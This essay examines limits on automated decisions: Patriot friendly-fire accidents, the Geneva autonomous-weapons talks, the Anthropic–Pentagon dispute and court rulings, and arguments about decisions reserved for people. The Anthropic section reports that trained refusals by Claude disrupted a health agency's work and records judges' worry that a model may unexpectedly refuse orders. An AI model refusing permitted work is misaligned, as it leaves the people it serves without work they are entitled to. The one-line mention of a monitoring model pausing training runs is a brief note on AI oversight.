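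The opposing argument is that a person with seconds to object is not really exercising judgement. A general who asked for Hawley's help described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at noticing the rare mistakes of a system that is nearly always right, as experiments on automation bias also suggest. Hawley says the Pentagon's older requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls, in which case the operator is mainly there to take the blame.

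The value of extra time depends on what the operator can learn in it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what their own system showed, and the plane's failure to answer identification signals seemed to confirm it. The RAF inquiry thought that a view of the wider airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. An operator with a minute may have time to check a second radar's data, but spending ten seconds looking at the same screen probably doesn't help.

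Officers therefore have to make most of the useful judgements earlier, when they decide which threats the computer should recognise, where it may fire and when to switch on automatic mode. They have hours or days for these choices, and a named commander can answer for them. They could allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles but require approval for anti-radiation missiles, which are easier to confuse with planes. Officers cannot foresee every case, though. This rule might have saved the Tornado if the crew had also had better information, but not the F/A-18, which the system took for a ballistic missile.

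### Friendly fire and faster approvals since 2024

Organisational errors like those of 2003 still contribute to accidents. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, blamed rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the ship's commander had "low situational awareness" (Marine Corps Times, 2025). According to Militarnyi, the failed equipment included the ship's IFF system. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* adds that people on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

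These accounts describe a crew that misread the situation and decided to fire, so the Gettysburg case is weak evidence about autonomy. Even less is clear about a friendly fire incident in Kuwait involving three American F-15s, which U.S. Central Command announced on 2 March 2026. All the pilots survived, and automation may have played no part. There are no public figures on how often weapons in service fire in automatic mode, so nobody outside the military can calculate how often they select the wrong target.

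Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to put such weapons into use faster. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Earlier that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record every delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

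Delay is a risk when drones are flying over military bases, so it is reasonable to count delays. But officials who have to justify every delay and no hasty approvals will tend to approve too quickly. The Pentagon could correct for this by also recording every false track and every friendly aircraft that a weapon misclassified, even when nobody fired. Hawley had heard reports of such close calls from the 1991 Gulf War, 12 years before Patriot shot down the Tornado.

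## Who sets limits on military AI

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for itself and can change it without outside approval. Other governments, legislatures and the companies that build AI models can also try to limit how armed forces use AI. In 2026 a UN conference in Geneva debated whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without two restrictions.

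### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Their most recent ban on a weapon, in 1995, covered lasers designed to blind people. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

Mexico, Brazil, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Ireland and Belgium were the main campaigners for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written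 with automated targeting in mind.

The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. The Science Diplomat reported that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. In a 2022 working paper, China suggested a narrow ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn by themselves. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, the ban would cover very little that armies would want, since commanders need to be able to stop their own weapons.

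The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed a broader ban in 2021. It would outlaw autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, for a limited time, in a limited area and away from civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

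Under these rules, a drone that targets soldiers by their body heat would be illegal, but a missile that searches a patch of open sea for warships for 20 minutes could be lawful. There is a practical reason to treat people and objects differently, because software can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell that a soldier is surrendering. But tanks have crews, and a ban on targeting people does not protect them. Patriot's automatic mode fires at missiles under supervision, so it would probably remain lawful, and the proposal might not have prevented the accidents of 2003.

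When the talks ended on 21 November 2026, the parties told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task goes slightly further than the group's previous one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. But the experts must also work by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate can block the text.

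Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Members can also leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would withdraw from the mine treaty, because they feared an attack by Russia.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

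American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed:

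1. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
2. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
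3. Amodei refused on 26 February.
4. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.
5. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, and two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

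Michael based his case for the label partly on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Before the Pentagon imposed the label, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

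### Elected government against an unreliable product

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president. If ten suppliers each wrote their own restrictions, officers would also have to know which rules applied to which program. Michael said Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called in real time, which would be useless to a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms.

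The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By that account, the Pentagon was defending its right to decide on such uses rather than a plan to carry them out.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Its objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. If an analyst needs a day to combine one person's public posts, travel records and lawfully bought location data into a profile, profiling a million people would occupy about 4,500 analysts for a year. The amount of labor required protects people even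 where the law does not, and a language model could remove most of that labor without any change in the law.

Tests can settle whether models are reliable, and the answer may change as models improve. Whether to close the gap in surveillance law is a political question that a company has no mandate to answer for the country. Anthropic's refusal could at most keep its own product out of such work until Congress decided.

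The Pentagon's democratic argument supports its right to choose another supplier. Anthropic did not dispute that right, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument gives much less support to telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. "Lawful use" also leaves the Pentagon a lot of freedom over weapons. The laws of war still bind it, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive.

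### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the wording of the laws helps explain why it won one case and lost the other:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
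|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

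In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

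The appeals court saw the same events as a contract dispute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential term, not because it supported AI regulation. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a new version might refuse more. The Pentagon could not avoid that risk by keeping an old version forever.

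Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers deceptive acts but not restrictions a supplier openly puts in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority has a point, because software that unexpectedly refuses an order can endanger soldiers whatever its maker intended. But the two disputed restrictions were contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

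Refusals that come from training are a more serious concern. They had already affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, in 2025, though it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Tests on the tasks that soldiers need would catch many such refusals, but not those that appear only in unusual situations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Other suppliers also train their models to refuse some requests and face the same uncertainty, so it is hard to see which of them the majority's reading would leave out.

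### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts, but other federal agencies may use its models. MeriTalk reported this split in April, after Lin temporarily blocked the government's wider ban and the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The government then removed the labels that Lin had blocked, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Lin made her order permanent in August, and the September ruling left the exclusion under the 2018 law in force.

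The separation has been only partial. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was publicly known by early December.

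### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

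The strength of the limit in OpenAI's contract depends on the Pentagon policy it refers to, Directive 3000.09. The directive does not always require a person to approve each target. If the Pentagon relaxed it further, the contract would allow more without being amended.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor, and OpenAI could reply that a modest limit in an active contract does more good than a strict one in a contract the Pentagon has cancelled. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

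### Congress and the Pentagon

Congress could settle both disputed questions by statute, but has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It also makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models. These provisions do not ban any conventional weapon or limit how far the military may use AI to analyse data about Americans. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap by exempting systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

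Reporting requirements are a weak restraint if nobody acts on the reports. One of the laws Hegseth used against Anthropic required him to notify congressional committees and to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His letters to the committees did not describe any other measure the Pentagon had considered. A judge acted on that omission because Anthropic could afford to sue.

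The Pentagon can move much faster. Hegseth's memo changed the terms for future AI contracts without a vote, and the new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. Vincent reports that the command's target date to begin operating, set in the internal memo of 30 November, is 1 October 2027. That is 15 months before the UN experts' mandate ends, so American forces may have chosen their weapons and trained their crews before a treaty text exists. A single command could still improve safety by setting one training standard and keeping one record of misidentifications.

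### Authority, knowledge and escape

Each rule-maker is weak in some way that matters:

| Rule-maker | Democratic authority | Technical knowledge | Speed | Enforceability | How to escape the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States acting together | Governments consent, but one can block the rest | Varies, with little access to military software | Years | Weak without inspections | Stay out of the treaty or leave it |
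| Supplier | None | Best on the model, limited on its use | Days | Weak for contract terms, stronger for trained refusals | Buy from another supplier |
| Legislature | Strongest, if elected | Depends on what officials and experts report | Months or years | Courts and control of the budget | Use vague wording or secrecy |
| Defence ministry | Indirect, through elected leaders | Best on missions, and able to test models | Days or weeks | Depends on internal discipline | Waive or rewrite the rule |

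A treaty on autonomous weapons would be unusually hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may differ only in a software setting, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. A treaty could still make the banned weapons harder to buy and sell openly. Its limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate would be easier to check after an attack, if states had to keep tamper-proof logs and show them to investigators.

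A supplier's restriction can apply at once, but it fails as soon as a competitor offers the same ability without it. The Pentagon could also run a model whose weights are public, which no company can withdraw. If all the leading suppliers refused the same use, the restriction would be much harder to avoid, but a few unelected companies would be making defence policy.

A legislature could use suppliers' knowledge by requiring them to disclose where their models fail. It could also require a model to pass independent tests before the military uses it for targeting. Companies could decline to sell for a particular use, with no penalty beyond losing the contract. Elected representatives would then have the final word without having to guess what the software can do. In an emergency, a defence secretary could waive the tests for a fixed period, provided that Congress was told within days and could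 end the waiver.

The main objection to a national law is that rivals would not have to obey it. An American rule that slowed down missile defence could cost lives if an enemy attacked with thousands of autonomous drones, so legislators have good reason to leave room for fast defensive systems. This objection barely applies to mass surveillance of Americans. Congress can restrict such surveillance without waiting for Russia to agree, and a weapons treaty would not cover it.

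## Whether some decisions should never be left to machines

A more reliable model could remove Anthropic's objection to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Some writers think people should make certain decisions no matter how good the software becomes. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Zeynep Engin and a group of academics and officials call these decisions the "non-delegable core".

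### The argument for a non-delegable core

The argument has five steps:

1. A government has rightful authority over people only if someone can justify its decisions to them and answer for its mistakes.
2. Answering for a decision means more than explaining it. Others must be able to punish, remove or overrule the person responsible.
3. Software can supply records and explanations, but it cannot bear responsibility. Authority passes between people, from voters to a parliament, a minister and an official.
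4. If software makes a decision, this chain ends in something that cannot answer for it.
5. For the gravest decisions, a person must therefore take part in the act of deciding. Supervising from a distance or checking results afterwards is not enough.

The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify beforehand. Engin and colleagues give bail, welfare and child protection decisions as examples, and leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. They add a second level for harmful patterns across many decisions. Removing one post from a social network rarely meets any of the four criteria, but removing millions can narrow what the public can discuss. They require an institution to monitor the totals and correct such patterns.

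Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, had reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In a 1976 book he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and would sometimes get them right, but on grounds that no person should accept. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" matters because Weizenbaum's argument rests largely on what computers lack, and would weaken if they acquired it. Engin and colleagues leave open whether software can judge as well as people, but on their account even a perfectly wise program would have no place in the chain of authority.

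There is a gap between the fourth and fifth steps, because the first four show that someone must answer for a decision but not that this person must be present when it is made. A commander who switches on automatic fire against missiles can answer for the result. The case for requiring presence is clearest where a decision needs moral judgement, because nobody can have judged circumstances they never considered. A speeding fine is coercive, but if the law fixes the amount and the camera is accurate, it is hard to see what an official would add.

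The core may also be very large. If it includes every welfare decision, South African officials would have to decide the cases of roughly 15 million people in the country's relief grant system. At five minutes each, this would take about 700 people a year (1.25 million hours). That is far from the "administrative paralysis" that the government's lawyers predicted, but five minutes is barely enough time to approve what the software suggests. At half an hour each, the work would take about 4,200 people a year.

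### Why better software may make the problem worse

Engin and the statistician David Hand describe an "accountability-capability paradox" in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). The better a system performs, the more reason agencies have to rely on it, and the harder it becomes to overrule. If an official reads 20 files a day and the software gets one in 20 wrong, the official encounters about one error a day. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the official encounters about one error every 50 working days, and any objection on the other 49 is a mistake. Most people in that position would learn to approve everything, leaving the software to make the decisions they sign.

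Further technical improvements increase this pressure, so Engin and colleagues look for a remedy in how institutions work. Their main example is Robodebt, in which they say the government gradually removed human review of debt notices. It is a poor example of the paradox, because income averaging was never accurate and staff raised the same false debts by hand. The dermatology doctors who used CORA are a better example, because they made more errors after seeing the software's answers than the software made alone.

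The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo is more hopeful in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). He agrees that expertise has long made government harder to oversee. An American agency once took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change a single air quality limit. But AI could make such decisions much easier to understand, for example by finding the assumptions behind a long technical record. Caputo would require a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and a new public procedure when an update changes the system materially. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards.

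These measures would help a court or a parliament find out what an agency did and who was responsible. They would be less help to an official who has 20 files to read and would have to contradict an accurate program to reach a different decision.

### Three objections to the core

Engin and colleagues reject the view that people have already made the decision when they write the rules. They argue that rules cannot settle the cases in the core beforehand, so whoever writes a rule has not decided a case they never foresaw. This is convincing for the Australian job seekers whose payments the software cancelled, because the law required someone to consider each person's circumstances. It is less convincing where the law leaves no choice. An official would also have had to cap Ms Pantellerisco's universal credit, and only a different rule could have helped her.

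Another suggestion is to have a second AI system supervise the first. Engin and colleagues answer that this lengthens the chain of authority without connecting it to a person. They are right about responsibility, but a second system can still prevent errors. For example, OpenAI's monitoring model can pause a training job before anyone has read the logs. Engin and colleagues accept this kind of use, since they want software to find the cases and patterns that people should examine.

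Engin and colleagues consider the strongest objection to be that well-designed software can be more consistent than an office of clerks, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but reply that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it. The disagreement is then about how much it matters that someone answers for the decision. Suppose judges wrongly jail 40 of every 1,000 defendants before trial, and software alone would wrongly jail 20. Insisting on a judge would mean wrongly jailing 20 more people for every 1,000 defendants. Engin and colleagues could say that the judge should use the software as an adviser, because they also believe that a state fails the public if it does without a system that would clearly improve results. But advice reduces errors only if the judge follows it when it is right, and the experiments on reviewers show that people often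 don't.

### Human officials as the alternative

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that agencies should ask whether a tool does a specific task better than the people who do it now. Officials get tired and favour information that confirms their beliefs, and groups tend to suppress dissent. Research they cite found that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly between officials. Another study estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Coglianese and Lai accept that software can learn human bias from its data.

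Bail is one of the decisions that Engin and colleagues reserve for people, so the two views conflict. The 42% is a forecast of jailing and crime rates, and it leaves out other things a judge might weigh, such as whether the defendant looks after a child. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself, and that algorithms are not ready for the emotional and moral side of judging people. This is a good reason to be careful about what a program measures. But it does not show that judges fairly weigh what can't be counted, and the racial differences in sentencing suggest that some do not.

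Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, opposes a general right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. One of Huq's examples is American sentencing, where federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines optional in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew too. Huq acknowledges that the old guidelines had faults and that a difference between two sentences does not by itself prove an error.

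Preferring human decisions to a machine's can also do harm outside the courts. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city went back to human judgment under community pressure and found far fewer of them.

Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. It must also respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. A person could then challenge a faulty system, but could not demand that an official decide the case again. Huq compares this with criminal trials, which use the standard of reasonable doubt even though courts applying it will convict some innocent people.

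The comparison leaves out that convicted people can appeal. Mr D, whose visa a computer cancelled because of an incomplete record, needed someone to read his file. A system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases may be very well calibrated and still be wrong about him. Meeting industry standards is also weak evidence of quality if most of the industry's products are poor.

Huq does not want machines to make decisions with an ethical component, and so partly agrees with Engin and colleagues about the core of decisions that machines should never make. But Huq's reason, like much of Weizenbaum's, is based on what machines cannot do, and it was about prediction tools. Language models can now write a reasoned answer to a moral question, so a limit with that basis is less secure than it was in 2020. Huq also sees a possible reason to keep people involved that does not depend on their judgement. An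 army may carry out fewer lethal drone strikes if a person has to approve each one.

### Whether a minister could answer for the system

A minister could take responsibility for a whole system without anyone having to read every file. Engin and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as normal before automation, when a minister answered to parliament for every decision that officials in the department made. Since no minister read all those files, the arrangement counts against their claim that the responsible person must take part in each decision.

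They could reply that each clerk in the old system had a name and a superior, while designers, buyers, operators and overseers share responsibility for an AI agent and can all blame each other. A law can partly fix this by naming one office-holder, as Australian statutes do, but it cannot ensure that the named person knows enough or acts on what they know. Ministers and department heads were in charge of Robodebt throughout, and it still took a royal commission to establish who was responsible.

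The named minister may also belong to the wrong government. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that govern AI in those services. If an AI system harmed a Scottish patient, the Scottish and UK governments could both refuse to accept the blame.

Abiri would not require a person in each decision either, as long as a body people recognise makes the rules and an impartial review can change both the result and the rule.

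A minister's responsibility could therefore be enough for decisions that follow fixed rules, under some conditions. The minister would have to approve the system after seeing how it performed on cases with known answers, receive regular error figures from someone outside the department, and be able to stop the system at once. Anyone affected would also need a quick way to have a wrong result corrected. The minister's responsibility would not be enough where the law requires a judgement about a particular person, because the minister would not have considered that person's case.

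### Software that may grant but not refuse

Under a middle position, software can approve an application, but only a person can refuse one. The reason is that a wrong approval usually costs the state some money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone without food. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit that is open to everyone who qualifies, and the software can confirm 7,000 of them from tax records. It pays those people at once, and officials read the other 3,000 files. At half an hour each, this takes 1,500 hours instead of the 5,000 needed to read every file.

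Huq is sceptical of giving human review only to people who lose, because reviewers will overturn correct refusals as well as wrong ones, and people with weak cases will appeal too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines wealthy parents who contest their children's deserved low grades and win. Huq adds that an official can add little if the law lists every relevant fact, and that correcting individual cases may delay fixing the system. The objection about appeals is weaker here, because officials read every doubtful file whether or not anyone complains. An official can still discover that one of the listed facts is false.

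The state can also approve a claim quickly and later demand the money back, as the Dutch government did with many childcare advances. A rule that lets software approve claims should therefore limit what the state can take back from people who gave correct information.

As with the queue for humanitarian aid, the rule fails when there is not enough for everyone. Suppose the budget for the 10,000 applicants covers only 6,000 people. If the software starts by paying the 7,000 claims it can confirm, the money runs out before an official reviews any of the 3,000 doubtful ones. If a third of the doubtful applicants also qualify, there are 8,000 qualified people for 6,000 places. To give them all the same chance, the office would have to reserve 750 places for the doubtful group and turn away 1,750 of the 7,000 people whose claims the software had confirmed. Some qualified people must be refused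 either way, so a ban on automated refusal only hides who chose them.

The shortage in humanitarian aid is far greater. Nowak, who built the queueing model, reports that 239 million people are in need under the UN's 2026 appeal and that its most reduced plan covers 87 million. No staff could read the files of the other 152 million. In rural Togo, a programme that used phone data to find the poorest households missed 53% of them. Choosing by area, a simpler method, would have missed 55–67%. A calibrated survey-based test would have missed about 37%, but it needed a household register that Togo did not have.

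People can still decide who should come first, such as the poorest, the sickest or those easiest to reach. In Nowak's design, a person sets how much weight each of these priorities gets and can veto the results, though Nowak has so far trained the model only on invented people. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the claim that writing a rule is not the same as deciding a case, because when aid is this scarce, the rule may be the only part of the decision people have time to make.

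### The ten cases compared

The theories can be tested against the systems, laws and experiments from Robodebt to the Pentagon dispute:

| Case | Who set the limit | Kind of limit | What went wrong | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Parliament | Need for legal authority | Wrong rule: averaged income | No, for over four years |
| Australian aged care | Government, in its Rules | Ban on human override | The form misses some needs; error rate unknown | Yes, but it restricts people, not the software |
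| Dutch childcare benefit | Legislators | Bans on discrimination and needless use of data | Biased selection, then ruinous recovery rules | No; the regulator acted afterwards |
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | EU legislators | Prohibition with exceptions | Nobody would fully explain the score | Partly, after a court ruling |
| Canadian and US agency rules | The executive | Conditions that depend on risk | Agencies could classify risky systems too low | Partly |
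| Reviewer experiments | Researchers | Human review | People accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice | Often not |
| Veterans' contracts | Agency staff | Human review | Missing text and false values | Unclear |
| Detroit face recognition | Courts and the Constitution; later a settlement | Probable cause; later independent evidence | Wrong match treated as proof | Not in 2020; the stricter rules came in 2024 |
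| Patriot | US Army | Operator control | Aircraft classified as missiles | No, in both accidents |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic | Contract terms | No wrong decision known; a dispute over authority | The terms held, but Anthropic lost the work |

People took part in several of the worst failures. Staff averaged incomes by hand in Robodebt's first year, Dutch officials accused parents, a Detroit detective and a magistrate approved an arrest, and a Patriot crew fired at the Tornado. Engin and colleagues do not claim that human involvement prevents errors, but it did not reliably produce accountability either. US Central Command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18, and Detroit paid Robert Williams without admitting liability.

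Their theory fits aged care much better. The official who signs the decision cannot change the funding level, so the official is present but not really deciding. Weizenbaum's argument also fits aged care, because the algorithm does not use the assessors' notes. His argument explains little about Robodebt, where the fault was in the arithmetic.

The idea of the core also leads to an unusual position on the dispute over Claude. Engin and colleagues hold that private companies cannot legitimately exercise the functions in the core. By that standard, it is illegitimate both for Anthropic to set military policy and for the Pentagon to let software choose whom to kill.

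Most of these cases allowed the comparison that Coglianese and Lai want. Outside the experiments, however, only Amsterdam clearly made it with a working system, and the city then shelved its fraud model. Their test is therefore useful in practice, but it cannot settle questions of authority, because averaging would have been unlawful even if it had been more accurate than the clerks.

Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated decision would have been most useful against Robodebt and the Dutch childcare model, whose faults affected large groups. It would have done little for Williams, because a detective can treat a lead as proof even when the software is excellent.

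The rule that machines may grant but not refuse has a mixed record too. The veterans' department says it followed a version of this rule because staff made every cancellation, but nobody outside the department can tell how carefully they did so. The rule would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because an official confirming each debt would have used the same averaging. It would have helped Mr D most, if the official had been required to read the tribunal's decision before cancelling his visa.
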